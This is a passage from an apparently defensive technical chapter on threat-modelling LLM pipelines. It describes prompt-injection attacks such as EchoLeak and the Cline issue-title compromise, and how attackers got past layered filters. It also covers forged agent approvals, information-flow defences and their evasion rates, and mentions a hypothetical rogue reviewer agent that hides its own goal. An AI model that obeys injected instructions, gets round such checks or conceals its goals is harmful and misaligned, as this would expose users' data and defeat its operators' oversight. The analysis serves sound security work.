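Schneider (2026), in *Vier grüne Häkchen, trotzdem gehackt* ("Four green ticks, hacked anyway"), says every component had passed its security review. Some of them still had ordinary flaws. The link filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed alternatives, and the list of approved domains included a service that could forward requests anywhere. A thorough review of either component could have found its flaw. Fixing either one would have closed this route, but a stranger's e-mail could still have steered a model with access to internal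 files.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside e-mails out of Copilot's context in some situations. This stops the attack at the first trust boundary, but Copilot's answers may omit relevant messages. Controls at the point where data leaves the pipeline are easier to get around. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, also began with an e-mail, but OpenAI's servers sent the data out, not the user's browser. Browser controls therefore could not have stopped it, and the user's company might have seen nothing in its own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

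### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a model to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the model by opening an issue, and the model could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) reported that an attacker could use an issue's title to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The first five crossings below are the route he described. The last two took place in February 2026.

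| Boundary crossing | What happens | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub user to triage model | The issue's title becomes part of the model's prompt | Tampering |
| Triage model to build machine | The model runs commands for the person who wrote the issue | Elevation of privilege |
| Build machine to shared cache | The attacker's code displaces genuine files and stores altered ones under the expected names | Denial of service, tampering, spoofing |
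| Shared cache to nightly release job | The job loads the altered files and runs them | Elevation of privilege |
| Release job to attacker | The publishing credentials leak | Information disclosure |
| Attacker to npm, a public software registry | The attacker publishes a version as Cline | Spoofing |
| npm to developers' computers | The altered version installs an extra program | Tampering |

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that giving the model these powers was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A review of the triage model alone should have caught that, but the reviewer might have accepted the risk because the model could read the code but not change it, and its machine was temporary. The severe consequences came from the cache, which every job in the project could use, even if the job's developer had never set up caching. The cache resembles a shared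 state in which any stage can write to any slot, and a diagram made from the jobs' own instructions could easily omit it.

Separating nightly from production releases gave little protection either. The registries tied credentials to the publisher or the package, so a nightly credential could also publish a production version.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer from the developers. In his tests on a copy of the project, the model followed the planted instructions every time. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so nobody noticed the mistake.

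On 17 February, someone used that token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that installed the legitimate OpenClaw agent. The release was available for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no stolen user data and no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) the overall impact was low, partly because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service.

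The thief probably used the route Khan had found. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had altered the cache. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the attacker came across Khan's public test before he announced the flaw. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

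The unauthorised release came eight days after Cline removed the triage model. Closing the first crossing does not undo what an attacker has already got across later ones, so a threat model should include how the team will revoke each credential and check that it no longer works. Cline now does this, and has also removed the cache from jobs that handle publishing credentials and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each new version carries a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it, which also helps against repudiation.

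### Attack trees

A list of crossings describes a single route. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the different ways to reach it. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, while an AND node requires all of them. Nagaraja and Bahsi built such trees for the healthcare assistant because threats listed by component were too abstract to rank. Their tree for the goal "Intervening in Medical Procedures" has five branches, any one of which is enough:

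- **Prompt injection.** The attacker gains a way to send prompts, for instance through a hijacked account or a leaked key, and then injects instructions directly or through outside content.
- **Session mismanagement.** Weak authentication, poor separation of users or leftover context lets the attacker take over a session or its memory.
- **Orchestration errors.** Missing checks, weak authentication or unchecked reuse of shared memory lets the attacker add, reorder or misroute tasks.
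- **Model tampering.** The attacker replaces, extracts or poisons the model. Poisoning is an AND node that requires access to the training data, active retraining and weak data filtering.
- **Interception.** The attacker changes messages between the user and the web application.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then identify four risks and score each by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

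| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's context affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each risk gets the likelihood of its easiest attack path, not an average of all paths. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 4 and can cause a misdiagnosis by itself. Unauthorised procedures usually also require a manipulated orchestrator, which is harder (2 or 3), so that risk gets a 3.

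The tree also shows how much a defence would achieve. If the hospital blocked prompt injection completely, the score would fall only from 20 to 15, because an outsider could still cause a misdiagnosis by intercepting messages, which has a likelihood of 3. These numbers are judgements that Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to check with healthcare and security professionals.

The precondition for prompt injection is too strict, like the one for memory poisoning. It requires a compromised prompt channel, but the EchoLeak attacker had compromised nothing before sending the e-mail. Indirect injection should have its own branch, starting with content the system reads in normal use.

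In the refund pipeline, an attacker who wants £400 for a £40 lamp could use text in the PDF, an edited receipt, an altered claim record or a changed prompt. All four attacks depend on the Payer sending £400. Checking the payment against the sales records therefore blocks them all, while a filter for injected text addresses only the first.

### Labels that travel with data

An attack tree covers only the paths that someone thought of. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, instead labels data and enforces rules based on those labels while the system runs. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result inherits the restrictions of both. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that this suits agents because untrusted data can lead to unsafe behaviour even if each message looks harmless.

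Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft with two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read the data. If a result draws on *a* and *b*, its permitted readers are those permitted to read both:

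readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

This rule would have prevented the lamp disclosure. Staff and the claiming customer may read the new claim, and staff and Maria Lopez may read the old one. Reasons based on both would therefore be labelled as readable only by staff, and code that checked the label would have stopped the e-mail.

FIDES works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, the system labels it.
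2. If the data would make the main model's context less trusted, the system stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a separate model without tools extract something limited from it, such as yes or no.
4. Before any consequential action, fixed code compares the labels with a policy.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 injected ones. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables mainly help the agent remain useful when the checks are in place. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

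| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three settings, FIDES recovers much of the task completion lost to the checks, but it still completes far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With the stronger model o1, completion in the travel setting rose to 68%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks. Other failures were intended, since many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real company has no such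 list of attacks.

In CaMeL, a related design, one model writes the plan using only the trusted user's request. A second model, without tools, processes untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance. The refund pipeline already has a fixed plan, so it would gain mainly from tracking where values came from, such as an account number supplied by the customer.

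*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) carries seven labels across several agents, for things like sensitive data, credentials and sending data outside. It holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole workflow, then blocks forbidden combinations, such as a path from a credential to an outgoing message.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, SafeFlow | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, SafeFlow |
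|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 71.8% | 11.8% | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentHarm | 62.7% | 12.7% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| RedCode | 68.2% | 9.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| SafeArena | 74.6% | 17.3% | 95.2% | 90.8% |

SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, but it also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 4.1 to 4.7 percentage points. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. The benchmarks include harmful requests from users as well as injections, so these rates are not comparable with those for FIDES.

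Two further tests are relevant to whether reviewers should follow whole paths. 25.4% of attacks succeeded when SafeFlow could use only the evidence at each step, and 12.4% when it could use everything upstream. The rate was 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could pass between agents.

SafeFlow offers no guarantee because a model assigns its initial labels. The average success rate rose to 22.7% for attacks designed to hide the evidence, split it between agents or disguise a tool's target. Related events can also appear unrelated if the record of where data came from is missing a link.

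All these systems have to deal with label creep, in which restrictions spread until they block legitimate work. In the refund pipeline, everything after the Extractor derives partly from the customer's e-mail, so a rule against paying on untrusted data would block every refund. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce label creep, using random tasks made up of connected tool calls and no language models.

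Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediaries handled the data. When 4 of 20 calls were sensitive, the share of tool calls that were restricted was about 5 percentage points higher in the star arrangement, in which a central orchestrator relays messages, than in the ideal arrangement. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents also helped, as did using more agents, though this added connections to monitor. No arrangement removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to lift labels.

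If the amount and the destination pass the Payer's sales-record check, the system could treat those two values as trusted. The customer's explanation would keep its untrusted label.

Information-flow control can also be slow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that running a model several times or tracking variables adds substantial delay. The delay matters less for a refund than for a live conversation.

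### Why stacked filters disappoint

Many teams would rather add another filter than label all their data. Suppose that a shop has four filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. But if all four miss the same attacks, 1 in 10 gets through, and the last three filters add nothing.

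Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Let *h* be the share of attacks that every filter misses, and suppose that the filters err independently on the rest. For each filter still to miss 10% overall, it must miss a share *r* = (0.1 − *h*)/(1 − *h*) of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all four is then

h + (1 − h) × r<sup>4</sup>

| Attacks that all four filters miss | Attacks that get through |
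|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 99 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

A shared blind spot of 1% makes the defence about a hundred times weaker than calculated by assuming that the filters fail independently. Filters can easily develop a shared blind spot. Ravia notes that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, so different developers may train their filters on much the same examples. Filters built on the same language model may also let through injections that use the same cover story.

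All four rows of the table assume the same 10% miss rate for each filter, so testing each filter separately cannot reveal a shared blind spot. To find one, the shop has to run the same attacks through all the filters and count how many get past every filter.

Even very different safeguards can fail together if an attacker has time to study them. In EchoLeak, researchers found a way past four that had little in common, one after another: a text classifier, a link filter, the browser's list of domains and Copilot's references to its sources. An early version needed the employee to click a link, a later one needed them to accept an invitation to a website, and the final version needed neither. Average miss rates are a poor guide to how well safeguards will stop such an attacker, who keeps the parts that work and revises whatever is still blocked.

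Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every important step in an attack tree. For the false £400 claim, a text filter and the Payer's check against the sales records would be a better pair than two text filters. The same wording might pass both filters, but it can't change the sales records.

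## Which threats recur, and their names in OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO

In Schneider's method, the analyst labels each step of an attack with a name from a published list of threats. Several lists exist, and each sorts threats differently, so the same step can have four or five names. A team designing a new pipeline also needs to know which threats recur across systems, because those deserve attention first.

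### Threats that appear in several models

This section compares four published threat models of different systems to find threats that recur. Each lists its threats individually and describes a complete system in which another component acts on the output of at least one language model. The four are not a random sample, and only the deployment pipeline has several language models working in sequence.

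- The **healthcare assistant** is the one that Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed in 2025.
- The **cloud application** is one of four scenarios to which Moia and colleagues applied STRIDE. It turns a user's request into a prompt, runs the code that the model writes, and returns the result.
- The **personal agent**, another of their scenarios, reads a user's e-mail and collects data from the user's device, such as its location.
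- The **deployment pipeline** is an invented system in MAESTRO's *Worked Example*. One agent reviews proposed changes to a company's software, another sets up cloud servers, and a third puts the new version into service once a person has approved it.

| Threat | Healthcare assistant | Cloud application | Personal agent | Deployment pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in content that a model reads | Indirect prompt injection | Web page | E-mail | Code comments, file names |
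| False data in a store | Patient data | Training or reference data | Reference data | Record of cloud resources |
| Impostor component | Task Planner | Application | Agent | Forged approval from the review agent |
| Disclosure of private data | Patient data | Personal and company data | Data from the device | Passwords and keys |
| Compromised or fake supply | Model updates | Application | Agent | Software packages |
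| Harmful code that runs | Scripts in the model's answer | Code the model writes | Commands hidden in an e-mail | Code under review |
| Overload | Floods, complex prompts | Service crash | Exhausted resources | – |
| Missing or altered logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tired human approver | – | – | – | Yes |

Six threats appear in all four models, but this is weaker evidence that threats recur than it seems, because Moia and colleagues wrote two of the models. At least seven of the 14 threats in their cloud application model reappear in their personal agent model in nearly the same words.

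The choice of checklist also affects which threats a model includes. STRIDE requires analysts to consider repudiation and denial of service, and the three models built with it include both. The deployment example uses MAESTRO, and its eight main threats include neither, although its list of assets mentions log tampering as a risk. It does include a threat missing from the other three models, in which reviewers approve releases without reading them because too many arrive at once.

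Analysts also use each other's lists of threats. The deployment example labels its threats with a taxonomy from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to other systems, so adding its cases to the comparison would partly count one list twice.

Real attacks are better evidence. Different people built EchoLeak, the Now Assist demonstration and Khan's route into Cline, and they targeted unrelated products. All three began with instructions in content that a model read, then misused authority the system legitimately held. These two threats therefore have the strongest evidence of recurrence.

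*Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes the same combination in an agent based on client work at Stevens's consultancy. The agent reads support tickets, queries a database and sends e-mail. Each tool has an owner and an access review, but often nobody is responsible for the chain between them. Through that chain, a customer's ticket can influence both what the agent looks up and where it sends the answer.

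### What each framework classifies

An analyst could file the false £400 claim, in which text in a PDF misleads the Extractor, under six frameworks.

| Framework | What it sorts | Entry for the false £400 |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Threats, by the property they violate | Tampering |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | The main risks to software that uses language models | Prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | The main risks to AI agents | Agent goal hijack |
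| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques, by purpose | Indirect prompt injection |
| MAESTRO | Parts of a system, in seven layers | Foundation models, agent frameworks |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Indirect prompt injection |

The STRIDE entry describes what has gone wrong with the record, the ATLAS entry how the attacker did it, and the MAESTRO entry where in the system it happened.

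OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list for LLM applications on 3 August 2026. The list below follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the examples are from the refund pipeline.

| Code | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Text in the PDF changes what the Extractor records |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | The reasons give Maria Lopez's address |
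| LLM03 | Excessive agency | The Payer can send any amount to any account |
| LLM04 | Supply chain | An attacker alters a library the pipeline uses |
| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | Someone adds a false rule to the company files |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | One claim causes 1,601 model calls |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | The Assessor invents a returns rule |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | The reasons reveal the Assessor's instructions |
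| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search by meaning returns another customer's claim |
| LLM10 | Improper output handling | The Payer uses the claim record without checking it |

The OWASP list includes attacks (prompt injection), design weaknesses (excessive agency) and harms (disclosure), so one incident can match several entries. If a customer's text made the Assessor search old claims and quote one in its reasons, the shop could reasonably record the incident under LLM01, LLM02 and LLM03.

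The ranking covers LLM applications in general, so a low-ranked risk can still be serious in a pipeline. Improper output handling ranks last, but every hand-off in the refund pipeline passes a model's output to another component.

**OWASP's list for agents.** OWASP (2025) released a separate list in December 2025 for systems that can act. Most of these examples are based on the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

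| Code | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A customer's text makes the Assessor argue for payment instead of judging the claim |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | A false record leads the Payer to send £400 |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The Assessor uses its access to company files on the customer's behalf |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier changes a tool's description |
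| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Loading a forged checkpoint runs an attacker's code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false lesson enters the Assessor's long-term memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | The Payer accepts an approval without checking who wrote it |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One wrong figure passes through every stage |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades an employee to approve |
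| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The Reviewer pursues a goal of its own and hides it |

This list fits pipelines better because ASI07 and ASI08 directly concern what passes between components. Neither has a close counterpart in the LLM list.

**ATLAS** is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

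Each ATLAS technique has a code and a maturity level. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it. Sending data out through an agent's tools (AML.T0086) is rated realized, while planting false data in a source that an agent's tool consults (AML.T0099) is rated only feasible. These levels are a rough guide to how much evidence there is for a threat.

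ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The following month, MITRE added lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one part of a system to another. *Secure AI v2 Release* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a further expansion that added more techniques, mitigations and case studies. Many of the techniques for agents are newer than the survey by Moia and colleagues, so its criticism that ATLAS covered attacks on LLM systems only to a limited extent is now less accurate.

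Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats.

| Layer | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model behind each of the first three stages |
| 2. Data operations | Company files, shared state |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the stages and passes on results |
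| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The run log |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions and payment policy |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The customer, the payment provider |

Many of Huang's threats are STRIDE categories applied to one layer at a time. Denial of service, for example, appears in at least four layers. The layers are most useful for finding parts that a diagram omits. The refund diagram shows neither the servers nor anyone who reads the run log, and layers 4 and 5 would prompt an analyst to ask about both.

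**NIST AI 100-2**, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks on machine learning in general, including image classifiers and other systems that don't generate text. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (harming availability, integrity or privacy, or misusing a generative model) and by what the attacker knows and can change. It is helpful for poisoned training data but less so for the hand-offs between stages, because it focuses more on the model than on the software around it.

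### Nine threats and their codes

The table below matches nine threats to the refund pipeline with the closest entries in STRIDE, both OWASP lists and ATLAS. The matches are interpretations based on each entry's name and definition. "None directly" means no entry is mainly about the threat.

| Threat | STRIDE | OWASP LLM (2026) | OWASP Agentic | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a document misleads a stage | T, E | LLM01 | ASI01 | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0093 |
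| An intruder alters a result in the shared state | T | None directly | ASI06 | AML.T0080, in part |
| A false lesson enters long-term memory | T | LLM05 | ASI06 | AML.T0080 |
| An attacker forges an approval | S, T, E | None directly | ASI03, ASI07 | AML.T0091.000, with a stolen token |
| The Payer misuses its authority for a customer | E | LLM03 | ASI02, ASI03 | AML.T0053 |
| The reasons reveal another customer's data | I | LLM02 | None directly | AML.T0057, if deliberate |
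| One claim causes 1,601 model calls | D | LLM06 | None directly | AML.T0034 |
| A supplier alters a tool or its description | T | LLM04 | ASI04 | AML.T0110, AML.T0011.002 |
| Nobody can prove who did what | R | None directly | None directly | AML.T0092, in part |

Some rows have two ATLAS codes because an attack has several steps. In the first row, AML.T0093 covers getting malicious text into a system through a channel the public can write to, such as an e-mail address, and AML.T0051.001 covers the model's exposure to instructions in that text.

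MITRE's two codes for a supplier's tool separate the attacker's action from the victim's. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) covers an attacker altering a tool that the agent already uses, for instance by changing its description. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0011.002) covers the victim using a poisoned tool. A shop can respond to the alteration by comparing each tool with an approved copy, and to the use of a poisoned tool by limiting what any tool can do.

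The row on proof has the weakest matches. Moia and colleagues also found no OWASP entry for missing logs and left that column empty in all four of their scenarios. They used the 2025 list, but the 2026 list has no entry on logs either. AML.T0092 covers an attacker who edits a user's chat history to hide what they did, which is only a small part of repudiation. A team working from the OWASP lists alone could easily forget to keep a usable record.

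### An altered claim record

In the shared-state row, an intruder replaces the account number in a claim record. This is clearly tampering under STRIDE, but it is harder to classify under OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO.

The nearest entry in the LLM list is data and model poisoning (LLM05), but that mainly concerns data that shapes how a model behaves, such as training data or reference files, whereas a claim record is the subject of a single decision. In the agentic list, the candidates are ASI06, since the record becomes part of the Assessor's context, or ASI07 if the intruder changes the record as it passes between stages.

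For ATLAS, the analyst might choose AML.T0080. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines this as manipulating a model's context to influence its answers or actions, and adds that the change in behaviour is persistent. An altered account number fits the first part of the definition but not the second, because it affects only one claim. AML.T0099 covers false data in a database that an agent reaches through a tool, so it doesn't fit the refund pipeline, where ordinary code passes the shared state to the stages.

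The codes change completely if the record is false for another reason. The table uses a false amount, which any of three forms of tampering could cause.

| How the £400 gets into the record | OWASP LLM | OWASP Agentic | ATLAS | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits the record | None directly | ASI06 | AML.T0080, in part | Slot permissions, signatures |
| Text in the PDF misleads the Extractor | LLM01 | ASI01 | AML.T0051.001 | Comparison with sales records |
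| Someone edits the Extractor's prompt | None directly | ASI01 | AML.T0080, in part | Comparison with an approved prompt |

STRIDE would put all three under tampering, distinguished only by element. The codes make the attacker's route explicit, which helps in choosing a control. But an analyst who had thought only of the PDF would write LLM01 beside "false claim record" and might not notice the other two routes. Describing the route in words before looking for a code is safer.

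### A forged approval

In the deployment pipeline, the review agent reads a proposed change and sends its verdict to the other agents through a message queue. An attacker can get a false "approved" into that queue by misleading the review agent or by writing the message directly.

| | The attacker misleads the review agent | The attacker writes the message |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to propose a change | Access to the queue |
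| STRIDE | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Spoofing, tampering, elevation of privilege |
| OWASP LLM | LLM01 | None directly |
| OWASP Agentic | ASI01 | ASI03, ASI07 |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001 | AML.T0091.000, with a stolen token |
| MAESTRO layers | 1 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Control in the example | Compare the verdict with conventional code-checking tools | Sign every message |

The infrastructure agent then sets up a test environment that includes any harmful settings in the proposed change, and the deployment agent reports that the test version is working. A person sees "approved" and "healthy" on the screen and approves the release, and the deployment agent releases the attacker's code using its own genuine credentials. Every stage has a record of approval that looks legitimate.

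MAESTRO calls this a confused deputy problem, because the deployment agent cannot tell a real approval from a manipulated one without independent evidence. As with the claim record, a signature would stop someone without the review agent's key from forging an approval, but a misled review agent would still sign a bad one. Comparing the verdict with the output of conventional tools could catch a misled review agent, but if this happens before the message enters the queue, an attacker can still replace the message afterwards.

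The deployment agent could instead check the evidence itself just before the release, as the Payer does when it looks up the original sale. This would work against both routes if the conventional tools can recognise the harmful code. They will miss some cases, whereas the shop's sales record shows exactly what the customer paid.

The person's approval adds little here because it depends on signals that the attacker has already influenced. The example's remedies include making the reviewer look at the planned changes before the approval button works, and limiting each reviewer to ten requests an hour. Neither remedy clearly fits in a table of codes that describes only how the false approval arose, so an analyst has to add ASI09, the entry on misplaced human trust, separately.

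### Where the frameworks do not line up

Threats usually fit more than one STRIDE category, as 10 of the 14 do in the cloud application. Remote code execution, in which an attacker gets a system to run their code, has four letters (T, I, D and E) because the code can change data, steal it, stop the service or gain further privileges. These labels are accurate, but they make totals by letter misleading because this one threat is counted four times.

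The same threat can also have different codes. Moia and colleagues classify remote code execution as LLM05:2025 in the cloud application and LLM01:2025 in the personal agent. The cloud application's weakness is that it runs whatever code the model writes, which is "improper output handling" in the 2025 list. The attack on the personal agent starts with instructions in an e-mail. Both choices are reasonable but incomplete, because the personal agent also needs to handle output safely and the cloud application's attacker also writes a malicious prompt.

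OWASP's codes change meaning between editions. LLM05 now means data and model poisoning instead of improper output handling, which has moved to LLM10. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so LLM03 no longer means supply chain. Moia and colleagues avoid confusion by including the year in nearly every code.

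MAESTRO's deployment example has a similar problem within a single document. It numbers its own threats T1 to T8 and also uses OWASP's older taxonomy, which is numbered T1 to T16, so "T8" means both an altered record of cloud resources and the lack of a traceable record of actions. The column of codes from the older taxonomy is headed "ASI", although the codes are not from the ASI01 to ASI10 list.

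Some of its labels also fit poorly. The example places leaked passwords under untraceability and a compromised software package under memory poisoning and rogue agents. In the newer list, ASI04 would suit the package much better. The nearest available labels may have been used to avoid leaving a gap, but an empty cell would have been more informative, because a reader who looked up memory poisoning would find little help with software packages.

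ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it has no natural place for a failure that nobody intended. Three OWASP entries can occur without an attacker: misinformation, cascading failures and rogue agents. ATLAS does cover attackers who exploit such failures. In AML.T0060, for example, an attacker publishes a harmful software package under a name that a model invented. But if the Assessor invents a returns rule and an honest customer loses a refund, there is no attacker's technique for ATLAS to record.

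In the deployment example, a mistake leads to an attack. The infrastructure agent adds a rule that opens a server to the internet. The change is part of an approved plan, so the dashboard shows success and the rule stays in place through later releases. Weeks afterwards, an outsider scans the network and gets in. ATLAS could help describe the outsider's actions, but the analyst would need ASI08 or plain words for the earlier steps, when the company had its best chance to prevent the harm.

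**The order of stages.** If a model orchestrated the refund pipeline, a customer's text could make the model skip the review. An analyst could record AML.T0051.001 for the text and AML.T0053, the use of an agent's tools, for the payment, but neither code covers the skipped review. In the agentic list, ASI01 would cover the changed goal and ASI02 the misused Payer, but again neither would cover the skipped review. The list of permitted transfers described earlier records it more directly than any of these codes.

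ATLAS is more specific about text that spreads between stages. AML.T0061 describes a prompt that gets a model to copy the prompt into its output, where it can reach other models. An attack could travel from the Extractor to the Reviewer this way, and neither STRIDE nor the OWASP lists have a name for it.

Mappings that are each defensible can also describe the wrong attack when an analyst combines them. Suppose one table links tampering with company files to LLM05, data and model poisoning, and another links LLM05 to AML.T0059, damaging a data set to make it less useful and waste people's time. A customer's accomplice who changes the return period in the files from 30 days to three years wants them to remain useful and trusted, so AML.T0059 doesn't fit.

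### What a mapping is good for

A mapping saves work when a team needs to find controls or explain a threat to someone who uses another framework. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including international standards and the EU's AI Act. If the shop's auditor works from one of those standards, the team can look up which of that standard's requirements apply to prompt injection.

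After finishing a STRIDE analysis, the team can also look for omissions by going through both OWASP lists and asking where each entry could occur. In the refund pipeline, ASI09 would prompt the team to ask about persuasive explanations shown to staff, which it would be unlikely to do from the per-element table. Conversely, a team that had used only the OWASP lists would discover that it had neglected its logs when it considered repudiation.

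A threat's code does not show how likely the threat is. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection is first in the 2026 list despite relatively few recorded incidents, whereas practitioners' concern about sensitive information disclosure closely matched the evidence. The small number of recorded prompt injections may mean that attacks are rare, or that victims record a data leak without discovering which injected text caused it.

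The 2026 edition at least makes such differences visible. OWASP (2026) says it tested the community's ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says expert opinion matches the incident record most clearly on excessive agency. This supports limiting the Payer's powers before spending much on detecting malicious text. Industry-wide incidents are still an uncertain guide to one shop's risks, and the shop's own history of disputed refunds may be more relevant.

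A code also doesn't prove that a control works. A team could write LLM03 beside the Payer and list "payment limit" as the control, and an auditor would see a risk with a matching control even if the limit was too high to stop the false £400 claim. The team has to test the control against the specific attack, and repeat the test when the pipeline changes.

The shop should record the edition or version beside each code and recheck its "None directly" entries after every release, since a later version of ATLAS or an OWASP list may add an entry for a threat that had none.

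## Whether STRIDE is enough for LLM pipelines

Each of the nine threats in the comparison with OWASP and ATLAS fits at least one STRIDE category, while the other lists left gaps. This is weak evidence for STRIDE, because most of those threats came from a STRIDE analysis. A threat that STRIDE does not help analysts find would not have been in the table.

Critics have three reasons to think that STRIDE misses important threats:

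1. It assumes that components behave in fixed ways, and language models don't.
2. Some serious harms involve no attacker.
3. In practice, analysts who use it overlook threats specific to models.

### Components without fixed behaviour

Microsoft's 2007 post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* calls threats permanent because a given design always has the same ones. Nearly two decades later, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues that threat modelling developed around software with known code paths and predictable outputs. Because a generative model's outputs vary, the analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare but severe outcomes.

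In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) make the same objection and adapt STRIDE to AI systems. In a sandbox test on one chatbot, their assessment reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 15%, but the test doesn't show whether ordinary STRIDE would have done as well.

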